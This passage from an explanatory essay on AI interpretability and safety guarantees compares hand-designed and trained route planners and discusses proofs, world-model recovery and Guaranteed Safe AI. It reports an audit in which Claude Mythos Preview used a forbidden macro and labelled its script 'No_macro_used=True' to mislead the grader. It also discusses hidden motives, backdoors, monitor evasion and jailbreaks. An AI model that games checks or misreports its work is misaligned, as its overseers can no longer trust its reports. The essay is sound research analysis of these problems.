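An earlier note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, suggested that whether researchers can ignore interference weights may be the "pivotal question" for analysing whole networks. Ignoring them is a problem for safety because effectiveness is an average over ordinary text. Stronger signals outweigh the connection from "IN" to "utions" in such text, but they might not on a strange input. Programs contain useless lines too, but an engineer can usually tell from the code when such a line would run.

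### Judging coverage by decisions

Coverage can also be judged by whether the labelled parts contain enough information to make good decisions, rather than by variance or connections. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, studied controllers that use a few features of a language model's activity to decide whether the model should help with a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. They compared the best possible controller given only those features with the best possible controller given the full situation.

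In one of their examples, the controller saw two on-or-off features, and both were off for two very different requests. One was a legitimate request about arranging an accessible meeting, and the other asked for fabricated documents. Human ratings gave each response a loss between 0 and 1:

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| accessible meeting | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

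A controller that could tell the requests apart would help with the meeting and refuse the documents, with an average loss of 0.05. One that can't tell them apart does best by refusing both, with an average loss of 0.3125. Better training can't close this gap, because the missing information never reaches the controller. Li and Shen chose this pair of requests afterwards as an illustration. Over their full sets of 80 and 96 cases, the gap was between 0.03 and 0.12.

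They also show that checking cases in pairs isn't enough. Suppose asking and helping are acceptable in one case, asking and refusing in another, and refusing and helping in a third. Any two of these cases share an acceptable response, but no response is acceptable in all three.

This measure would weight the flood signal properly, according to how bad the mistakes it prevents would be. But someone has to list the situations and rate how bad each response would be, so the measure can't account for a danger missing from the list.

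The same test applies to designed planners. Version A's state contains the same atoms on a flooded morning as on a dry one, so even a perfect search must choose the same route on both.

### Preconditions without end

A builder can add `not flooded(R)` to the preconditions of `drive`, but the road also has to be free of fallen trees, the bridge has to bear the van's weight, and the van needs fuel. However many requirements the builder writes down, somebody can always think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. His 1980 example was a rowing boat, which can be used to cross a river only if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other.

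The closed-world assumption makes omissions more dangerous. If the builder adds the new precondition but nobody connects a flood sensor, `not flooded(bridge)` is true every morning, and the van sets off just as it would if the builder had forgotten the precondition.

A builder can reverse this default by requiring a positive fact such as `confirmed_passable(R)`. The van then stays in the depot when data is missing, which is safer but means fewer deliveries. This doesn't solve the qualification problem, though, because whoever confirms that the road is passable has to decide what to check.

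Engineers usually limit the problem by declaring *operating conditions*, which for self-driving cars they call the operational design domain. The firm might allow Version A to plan routes only when the river is below 2 metres, the temperature is above 3°C and the closure feed is less than ten minutes old. Otherwise, a dispatcher decides. One measurement can stand in for many preconditions that nobody has listed. A low river makes it unlikely that the approach is under water or that debris has damaged the bridge, and a temperature above 3°C makes ice unlikely, even though the map has no entry for it.

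Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a vehicle that engineers validated under certain assumptions about weather and sensors must keep checking that those assumptions hold, and must work out what follows when they don't. Zou adds that learned world models don't usually represent such assumptions explicitly. The firm could still put the same limits around Version B, but choosing them would involve more guesswork. An engineer can go through Version A's preconditions and identify the assumptions behind each one, but for Version B would have to rely mainly on the range of mornings in its training data.

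Some hazards will still occur inside the declared conditions. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and the moonrise that set off the false alarm at Thule would have been within any limits the radar's designers were likely to set.

### Finding a danger and ruling one out

Each planner's labels are incomplete on at least one side, so we need to know what incomplete labels can be used for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires nearly full coverage, but finding a particular danger may require very little.

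Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report such a finding from an audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and put `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. The autoencoder's text described this variable as a trick to mislead the grader, though the model had written nothing of the kind. The investigators could learn this without explaining the rest of the model's activity. The autoencoder's text is sometimes wrong, but here it gave them a specific claim to check, and the script did contain the macro.

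If the text had mentioned no trick, the researchers would have learned much less. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so using it on more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript is impractical. When measuring whether a model suspected a test, the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, which probably explains why they missed some suspicions the model had openly written down. But even the explanations for tokens next to those passages didn't mention them. The researchers also worry that some information can't be put into words, such as the trigger for a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off.

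When an audit misses most hidden motives, a positive result can be much stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden motive, and an audit detects it 15% of the time, which is about the best that the auditing agents managed without training data. Suppose the audit also raises a false alarm for 1% of models without one. A positive result then raises the probability of a hidden motive from 10% to 62.5%, while a clean result lowers it only to 8.7%. For a clean result to lower it to about 0.1%, the audit would have to detect 99% of hidden motives.

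Even this calculation needs a detection rate, and the 15% comes from a motive that researchers had planted. Nobody knows the rate for a motive that arose by accident. An FVE of 0.8 can't substitute for that rate, because an auditor can't learn from it what the missing fifth contains. The missing fifth may not be a random sample, either. If developers trained a model until it stopped setting off their monitor, any bad motive that survived would probably be in a part the monitor doesn't cover.

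Partial coverage is therefore quite useful for some jobs. Lindsey lists two that Anthropic's interpretability team now works on: catching misbehaviour as it happens and investigating its causes afterwards. A few correct labels can be enough for an investigator to explain a known incident, but they aren't enough for a developer to claim that a model has no hidden goal.

Limiting what a network can do can sometimes rule out a danger, even if no one understands the whole network. A plan validator, for example, would keep Version B's van off any road that the state lists as closed, whatever the unlabelled activity does. Researchers can also try to prove that selected steps of a learned model are correct, which the next section covers.

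Engineers can rule out much more with Version A. For instance, they can establish that its routes never depend on a customer's surname, because the map, the goal and the state don't include surnames and the search has no other inputs. No audit of a large trained network has established anything comparable. But this kind of argument applies only to dangers that would have to come from inside the planner, and Version A still sends the van into the water on the flooded morning.

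## Routes from discovered representations to guarantees

Large trained networks lack guarantees like those for Version A, the planner with the hand-written map. Today's tools may be too weak, or a representation nobody specified may be unable to support a guarantee at all. Small networks help decide between these explanations, because a guarantee for even one ordinary trained network would refute the second.

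### Proving a bound from an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such guarantees for 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had one layer and was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The most direct proof finds a network's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) and counting the right answers, but every extra number in the input multiplies the computation by at least 64. To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the answer.

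This structure lets a proof deal with many inputs at once. Suppose the input is 5, 12, 40, 7. The network must get it right if it gets right every input that ends in 7, has 40 as its largest number and contains at most one other number, either 5 or 12. There are far fewer of these simple inputs to check. A still shorter proof uses more of the explanation to sort the simple inputs into groups, and checks only a worst case for each group:

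| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| check only the simple inputs | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| check only a worst case for each group of simple inputs | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and establishes almost as much.

The shorter proofs assume that any detail they leave out does as much harm as it could, so an incomplete explanation weakens the bound but can't make it false. This worst-case assumption is much safer than relying on the fraction of variance explained, which counts a small unexplained remainder as unimportant whatever it does. It also makes the coverage requirement precise, at least for what happens inside the network.

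Gross and colleagues also partly meet the prediction requirement. The second proof identifies particular inputs that the network is certain to get right. A few thousand random tests would limit the average error more tightly than the proof does, but they would not guarantee the result for any input outside the sample. The proof offers no guarantee about edits.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees for longer and deeper networks is that small unexplained errors could reinforce one another. Suppose each layer can double the error it receives and add 0.01 of its own. After L layers, the worst-case error is 0.01 × (2ᴸ − 1), which is about 10 for 10 layers and over 10,000 for 20. The errors in the real network may mostly cancel, but that would have to be proved, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short proof exists.

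*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports this problem in an attempt to automate the proofs. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to describe several layers. The paper gives a method for turning any crosscoder into a proof about its network and tests it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The method gave an informative bound for a single layer of one type, but its bound for the whole model was too loose to rule anything out.

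Proofs are a demanding test of explanations, even at a small scale. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Earlier explanations of these networks had missed much of their structure. The paper's fuller explanation produced bounds for a large fraction of the networks, and many of those without a bound turned out not to work as it described. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found a similar gap in a well-known account of networks that do clock arithmetic. That account described one layer only by listing its output for every input, which does not compress the layer's behavior.

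Other researchers prove less about the network but apply their proofs to more realistic ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with image-recognition networks. They looked for a circuit C whose output stays within δ of the full network's output for every image z in a small region around a chosen image x:

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ whenever ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

They joined the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then used a program called a verifier to bound the difference between them over the whole region. Circuits that researchers chose by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image. For the van, a proof like this could show that an explanation of one morning also holds for all very similar mornings.

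*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tried something similar with language models. It bounded the gap between a layer and the sparse features that researchers use as a stand-in for it. Rewording the input often changed those features. In one case, replacing a word with a synonym changed the strongest features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. Special training of the stand-in reduced the certified gap at one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%, but the proof still guaranteed only that two or three of the top 20 features would survive a rewording. This instability may come partly from GPT-2 itself, since swapping one synonym changed its next word 21% of the time. The verifiers can't yet handle the whole model, so each certificate covers one layer.

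### Recovering a world model from a planner's choices

Researchers can also infer a planner's model of the world from its choices, without looking inside it. Suppose a van's attempt to cross the bridge succeeds with probability P. Researchers offer the planner two goals, to succeed on at most r of its next n attempts or on more than r, and its first action commits it to one of them. If the planner is competent, it chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. They repeat this with different values of r. If n is 100 and the planner switches goals when r is about 90, it is acting as though P is about 0.9.

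Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this idea into a theorem. It makes these assumptions about the environment and the planner:

- There are finitely many states and at least two actions, and the probabilities never change.
- The planner can get from any state to any other, and it always sees the full state.
- It always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
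- For every goal made of up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

An algorithm can then recover an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from the planner's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.9, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. Planners that handle longer goals must have more accurate models, whatever their architecture. A second theorem shows that a planner that optimizes only for the next step need not reveal anything.

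The bound is much less useful for rare events. If a flood blocks the bridge on one attempt in a thousand, the bound allows an error of 0.0047 at the same n and δ, nearly five times the true probability. A planner could therefore treat floods as impossible and still satisfy every assumption.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in an artificial world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe their whole environment.

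The recovered model has readable labels because the auditor wrote the list of states and used it to set the goals. This avoids the uncertainty of labelling a direction after training. But the method can't discover a state that the auditor left off the list, so the auditor is still responsible for external coverage. The theorem also doesn't show that the planner uses the recovered model to plan. The planner's choices contain the information, but the network may not have a separate part that an engineer could edit.

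We also can't expect a planner to be good at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if a planner of a common type falls at all short of the best possible performance, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal long enough that the planner fails more often than that. Roughly, this is because small shortfalls accumulate. If a planner's chance of achieving one sub-goal is 99% of the best possible, its chance of doing so 69 times in a row is about half the best possible. The result rules out a planner that is reliable on goals of every length, but not one that is reliable on the goals a delivery firm would set. It also applies to imperfect designed planners, so it isn't a reason to prefer designed planners.

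Their alternative is to certify selected transitions. For each one, they test the planner on goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition and no other. If the planner passes with a failure rate δ below one half, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P at 0.9, n at 100 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.017, compared with 0.045 under the earlier theorem. Longer goals shrink only the first term, so for a fixed δ the earlier bound eventually becomes tighter.

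In a maze with 625 positions, the agent reliably found a key and a door when they were at certified transitions. When a pen and paper were at uncertified transitions, the agent often went round in circles. This agent planned with a table of estimated probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how well certification would work on a neural network.

To issue a certificate, the auditor must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. City records might let the firm certify how Version B, the trained network, represents bridge closures, but they wouldn't help with a kind of flood that nobody has recorded. Lu and colleagues proved that, outside the certified transitions, a false world model can explain a planner's behaviour as well as the true one.

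### Training that fixes a meaning in place

Developers can train a network so that they know where it represents a concept, instead of searching for the representation after training. Concept labels partly achieve this by penalising a unit called `pedestrian` when it misses a pedestrian. But the labels only affect when the unit activates, and the rest of the network may still not use its output.

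*Interchange intervention training* controls how the network uses the unit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022). It trains the network on the same kind of swap used to test the "bridge closed" direction. The developers reserve some units for closures and write a small algorithm for how closures should affect the route. They then swap those units' values between mornings, and training adjusts the weights whenever the network's route differs from the algorithm's.

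This also discourages hidden copies, because the swap would fail if another part of the network still represented the bridge as open and overrode the reserved units. A network that passed every possible swap would carry out the algorithm exactly, by the definition of causal abstraction. It would then meet the editability requirement for closures, because an engineer could set the reserved units and know what would follow. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on small tasks involving handwritten digits, navigation instructions and artificial sentences. In practice, developers can train on only some of the swaps, so unless they can prove more, they must still rely on testing samples and the 3/n bound for new mornings.

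*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which part of a network learns from which data. Each training example normally adjusts all the weights. Gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments, so the firm could let closed mornings change only one region of Version B. The team used the method to confine a subject to one region of a language model with about 0.7 billion parameters, then deleted the region. The model got worse at the subject, and a little retraining didn't restore the ability. Developers could use this to remove a dangerous skill, but it gives them much less control than a `bridge_closed` entry, because the region holds whatever training put there and there is no proof that none of the skill was learned elsewhere in the network.

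A third method makes all parts of the network easier to trace without assigning them meanings. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a Python string, they isolated circuits small enough to draw. This improves internal coverage, since a reader can follow every connection in the circuit, but people still have to label the neurons afterwards. The models were also less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and the researchers couldn't keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

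### Replacing the network with a program

The firm can replace the network with a readable program if the program can do the same job. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an early method for doing this. VIPER trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to copy a network's choices.

Simple copying works badly because the tree's small mistakes lead it into situations that the network never met. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, asks the network what it would have done in each situation, and retrains the tree on the answers. It also gives more weight to situations where a wrong choice is costly, using

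V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of acting well from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first. For the van, the wrong route costs 4 minutes on a clear morning and perhaps an hour when the bridge is shut, so the tree would give priority to learning about closures.

One extracted tree provably never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and another provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both trees received positions and speeds as inputs, so they did not have to infer them from raw observations.

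More recent work extracts richer programs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, trained small networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. The networks read their input one item at a time. Their method simplified the networks and turned 32 of them into correct Python programs without help from a language model. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer before training so that they could automatically convert it into a program afterwards.

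A short extracted program can meet the prediction requirement, and its internal coverage is complete because only that program is running. Whether it meets the edit requirement depends on the kind of program. A decision tree for the van might test for queues, closures and the time of day in dozens of places without containing a map. If the ring road became 2 minutes slower, an engineer would have to change many of those tests and could easily miss one. To get Version A's guarantees, the firm would have to extract the world model and the goal separately and run a search over them.

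Extraction can also lose useful behavior that the network has learned. Version B had learned to avoid a flooded approach that nobody had put on the map. If floods are rare, a tree that copies nearly all of Version B's choices might still fail to avoid them, even though the firm would have a proof about the tree. The firm could keep this behavior by using the network as the planner and the tree only to explain it, but the proof would then cover the explanation and not the planner.

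### Whether these successes still count as discovered

Someone who favours designed modules can object that training in fixed meanings and extracting programs work only by turning discovered representations into designed ones. In the first case, developers decide what the reserved units mean before training. In the second, they choose a programming language with a fixed meaning and discard the network. If guarantees come from this conversion, the objector would say, advocates of discovered representations have conceded the argument.

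A guarantee needs a precise statement of what a part should do and some way to check that the part does it. Labelling parts, however successfully, can't replace either. But the statement can come after the part is built. STRIPS was in use for well over a decade before Lifschitz gave it a satisfactory semantics, even though people had written every line of it. Gross and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, then worked out how they functioned and proved bounds without changing a weight. People chose the specification, which was to output the largest of four numbers, but the proof used a mechanism discovered in the trained networks. This shows that, for at least one kind of network, a guarantee can rest on a discovered mechanism.

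Extraction also involves more discovery than the objection implies. VIPER's designers decided what a test in a decision tree means, but the trained network determined which tests the tree contains. Similarly, Geffner proposes using data to learn the content of action descriptions whose form people have designed.

The distinction between designed and discovered representations still matters for anything the specification omits. The firm can train Version B to represent closures in known units because it anticipated closures. Version B's response to floods remains as hard to find as before, since nobody reserved units for floods. Training a network to give certain units fixed meanings therefore provides some of Version A's guarantees, but like Version A's, they cover only what the builders foresaw.

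### What identifiability theorems require

A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence and the stated assumptions together allow only one answer. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is an identifiability result with an allowance for error. Without strong assumptions, the evidence usually allows more than one answer.

Suppose temperature T and traffic R are independent, and each follows a bell curve of the same width centred on zero. The combinations (T + R)/√2 and (T − R)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a network that learned them would fit the data exactly as well as one that learned temperature and traffic. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that, for any set of independent factors, infinitely many thoroughly mixed alternatives fit the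 same data.

Choosing between representations that fit the data equally well requires further information. This could come from labels for some examples, experiments that change one factor at a time, or several tasks that use the same concepts, which can also rule out reasoning shortcuts. Many theorems of this type leave the order and scale of the recovered factors open, so someone still has to work out which factor is, for example, temperature. The conclusion is also only as reliable as the assumptions. Richens and colleagues assume that an auditor can list the states, for example, but no such list exists for real streets.

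A proof doesn't necessarily remove rival explanations either. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with six components in which the first component alone always produces the right output, and so do the second and fourth together. Each is a circuit that provably agrees with the network on every input, but they have no component in common. The firm could use either circuit to predict outputs, but it would need further evidence to know which component to edit.

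### The hardness of finding circuits

Even when there is a right answer, finding it may take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of most transformers. One task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network on a single input. This task is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Most experts believe that P does not equal NP.

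Engineers often solve NP-complete problems of moderate size with SAT solvers, which many planners use. The harder task is to find a small circuit that agrees with the network on every possible input. Even checking one candidate requires ruling out disagreement on every input. Adolfi and colleagues place this task among the hardest problems in a class called Σ₂ᵖ. It too has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. If NP and Σ₂ᵖ are different classes, the task also cannot be translated efficiently into a single problem for a SAT solver. That assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and both are unproved.

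Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies the problem of finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a network's decision with a given probability. It proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can get reasonably close to the smallest size unless P = NP.

Adolfi and colleagues found that the search is hard in general even when quantities such as network depth and circuit size are kept small, because the problems are *W[1]-hard*. This result depends on a different assumption from P ≠ NP, which isn't a strong enough foundation for such results, as the lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* explain. In its most familiar form, the assumption is that no algorithm can always take a group of n people and find k who all know one another in f(k) · nᶜ steps,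 where f is any function of k and c is a constant.

Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis provided one. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum note in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem* that the hypothesis implies the assumption about groups of acquaintances. The hypothesis is now known to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that takes about 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n) steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

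The W[1] results have therefore lost one source of support, but their own assumption hasn't been refuted, and researchers can still adopt it directly. The results that assume P ≠ NP are unaffected. The new algorithm also won't help engineers find circuits any faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the fastest version of OpenAI's method is an exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

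All these results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also found that some useful tasks are easy, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the network's answer on one input, along with at least one neuron the circuit can't do without. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, so this is better for locating a part that matters than for producing a short explanation.

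Developers can avoid some of the search by choosing a representation's location before training. If the firm reserves units for closures, it doesn't have to search every possible circuit for where closures are represented. It still has to check that the rest of the network uses those units as intended, and a proof covering every possible morning can be hard to find even when the location is known.

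## The cost and reach of designed modules

Useful proofs about large trained networks may be a long way off, and companies are already putting planners to work. A regulator could respond by requiring developers to build high-stakes planners from designed modules, like those of Version A, the planner with the hand-written map. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. Planners whose mistakes could be catastrophic need guarantees as well as good test records.
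2. Designed modules can provide those guarantees.
3. Discovered representations can't provide them yet.
4. The loss of capability is bearable.

The premise about discovered representations is fairly safe for now because researchers have proved informative bounds only for small networks or small parts of larger ones. But it could become false, so a rule based on it would need a review date.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for the need for guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 17-author position paper. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. They also report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

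The example of bridges supports a weaker premise than the one above. As Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, engineers estimate how likely a bridge is to fail rather than prove that it will stand. Nobody has a proof that a drone can't crash. The premise is plausible if a "guarantee" can mean a well-founded limit on the failure rate, as Dalrymple and colleagues allow.

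Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that the whole planner has to be designed. If a plan validator checks the routes proposed by Version B (the trained network), only the validator and its map need designed semantics, so much less capability is lost.

### Whether designed meaning scales

Designed modules can provide guarantees about routes on a map of one city, but it is much less clear that they could provide them for a planner that has to understand most of what people understand.

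*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that neural networks are hard to interpret because of what they have to represent, not because they are made of matrices. A network trained on all human text has to represent nearly everything people write about, so the essay predicts that any other kind of model that matched GPT-4 at predicting text would also be very hard to interpret. It adds that specialists spent decades building separate systems for translation, speech and images, and that simple networks overtook them within a few years. Wentworth doubts that a designer's labels tell us much, whereas this essay implies that there would be too many things to label.

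The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion, locating the unlabelled parts of ordinary machine learning in the learned content. People write and understand both the learning algorithm and the program that uses what it learns. Storing the learned content as a graph of probabilities or a library of small programs would still leave an enormous amount of it. Byrnes accepts that a system can write a readable program for recognising handwritten characters, but argues that a model that also covered etiquette, the colour of tyres and the tricks of advanced mathematics might be a billion times more complicated. Byrnes also doubts that anyone could automatically put English names on the intuitions of a great physicist. Byrnes expects deep networks to be even harder to read, but considers them a low standard for comparison.

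One reply is that people have already written huge models that are both useful and readable, such as game engines that simulate physical objects, Pixar's software for modelling light, and simulators of worldwide epidemics. Perhaps no single person understands all of any one of them, but a programmer can look up how a particular part works. But each covers a limited subject, and people already had a good theory of light before they wrote software to simulate it.

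Version A suggests why both sides have a point. Its designed meanings extend easily to more things of a familiar kind, but adding new kinds is harder. Expanding its map from one city to a whole country would add many roads but no new rules. The same `drive` action would cover every road, and so would the proof that closing a road leaves unaffected deliveries alone. Ice, parades, strikes and drivers who ignore signs would each need their own entries and might interact with one another. A builder would have to consider 45 pairs for ten such conditions and 499,500 for a thousand. This difficulty matters for a general-purpose planner, which would have to deal with a great many kinds of thing.

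*Research Agenda*, an essay on building standalone world models, suggests separating how a system learns from what it produces. On its account, old symbolic systems failed because searching directly for the right symbols is a bad way to learn. A system could learn by any method, as long as it ended up producing the shortest description of its data in a language such as Python. A neural network would be a poor description by this measure because each weight would add to the length.

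The essay's evidence that this is possible is that people understand their own world models. We think about an economy in terms of companies and a body in terms of organs, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind. But people can recognise a friend's face without being able to write down how, and the essay concedes that parts of our world models may be accessible only to intuition. The shortest program isn't always readable either, as competitions to write tiny programs show. One of the plan's three main subproblems was still almost untouched when the essay appeared.

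A more modest reply is that a planner's modules can be useful even when nobody can read their contents. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* discusses a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that has a trained world model, a fixed cost, and a separate "actor" that searches for action sequences that minimise the cost. An engineer would know that the system chose an action because its world model predicted a low-cost result. If researchers could decode the predicted states, they could check a plan for disasters before the system carried it out.

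The essay warns that training the modules together might blur the boundaries between them, so that the world model starts making decisions. MuZero gives some support to this concern, since its learned model is accurate mainly for the actions its policy favours. Byrnes separately objects that knowing a module's role may not provide a useful way to control it. An engineer can limit how many steps ahead a search looks, but doesn't know how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and such a plan may need fewer than a good one.

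### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a readable planner. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components around whatever AI system a developer wants to use:

- The *world model* describes mathematically what would follow from the system's outputs.
- The *safety specification* defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

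For the van, the world model might be the road map with a range of possible driving times. The specification might be that the van never enters a closed road and never misses a hospital delivery. The verifier would check each route Version B proposes.

The definition also requires the world model to include every potential effect that matters to the specification. The whole proposal depends on this external coverage. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the world model by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still.

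An obvious objection is that no model of the world is exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that it only has to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. Let f(s, a) be the state that really follows from action a in state s, and let F(s, a) be the set of next states that the model allows. The model is sound if

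f(s, a) ∈ F(s, a) for every state and action it covers

If every sequence of states the model allows is safe, then the real sequence must be safe too, because it is one of them.

Suppose the model allows 6 to 20 minutes for the bridge and 10 to 14 for the ring road. A parcel due in 25 minutes can take either route. For a parcel due in 15 minutes, the verifier will approve only the ring road, even though the bridge usually takes 7. Wider ranges are more likely to include the actual travel time, but they rule out more good plans, so the added safety makes deliveries slower. If a flood holds the van on the bridge for 40 minutes, the model wasn't sound and the guarantee didn't apply.

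The guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is actually safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the van's model is wrong on at most one trip in 10,000. The guaranteed minimum probability of safety is 99% for a day of 100 trips but only 2.6% for a year of 36,500 trips, although the true probability could be much higher.

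Guarantees that cover only a few steps are easier to get, and engineers can chain them together. In one arrangement, a more capable controller drives, with a simple, trusted one as backup. The verifier checks only that the simple controller could still recover over the next couple of steps. For instance, Version B could choose every turn as long as a safe route back to the depot remained open. A monitor would also compare the model's predictions with what happened and hand control to the simple controller if the two diverged.

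### What the critics dispute

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. That is a problem for proofs about networks, but not for a verifier that checks each proposed route. A more serious objection to the proposal is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing particular threats and working out whether each is real.

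Dickson illustrates what formal verification does in practice with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the tool PropCheck to guarantee that software bugs wouldn't make the lander fail. The guarantee didn't cover the landing as a whole, or even failures caused by a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would provide a valuable reduction in the failure rate, but only from about 50% to about 40%.

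The critics' case is strongest in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below some bound. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the person. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the paper also proposes something much easier, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. This seems achievable, but a new pathogen not on the list would get past it, just as the flood gets past Version A.

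Dalrymple and colleagues reject the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can only threaten humanity if it can make complicated plans that work, so anyone who fears such a system must think that accurate enough models are possible. This shows that an accurate model could exist, but not that people could read it. The only one might be a discovered representation inside the dangerous system. They expect that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either readability or accuracy. They suggest specifying a set of possible actions for each person and proving that the plan is safe whichever actions people take. This is sound if the sets are large enough, but few plans are safe against everything people might do.

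They also answer that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them explicitly. Zou agrees that explicit assumptions are valuable, and a regulator can dispute an assumption only after somebody has written it down.

### What happened to the programme

Dalrymple launched a £59 million programme to develop these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to use AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and transport, and to persuade governments and developers that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

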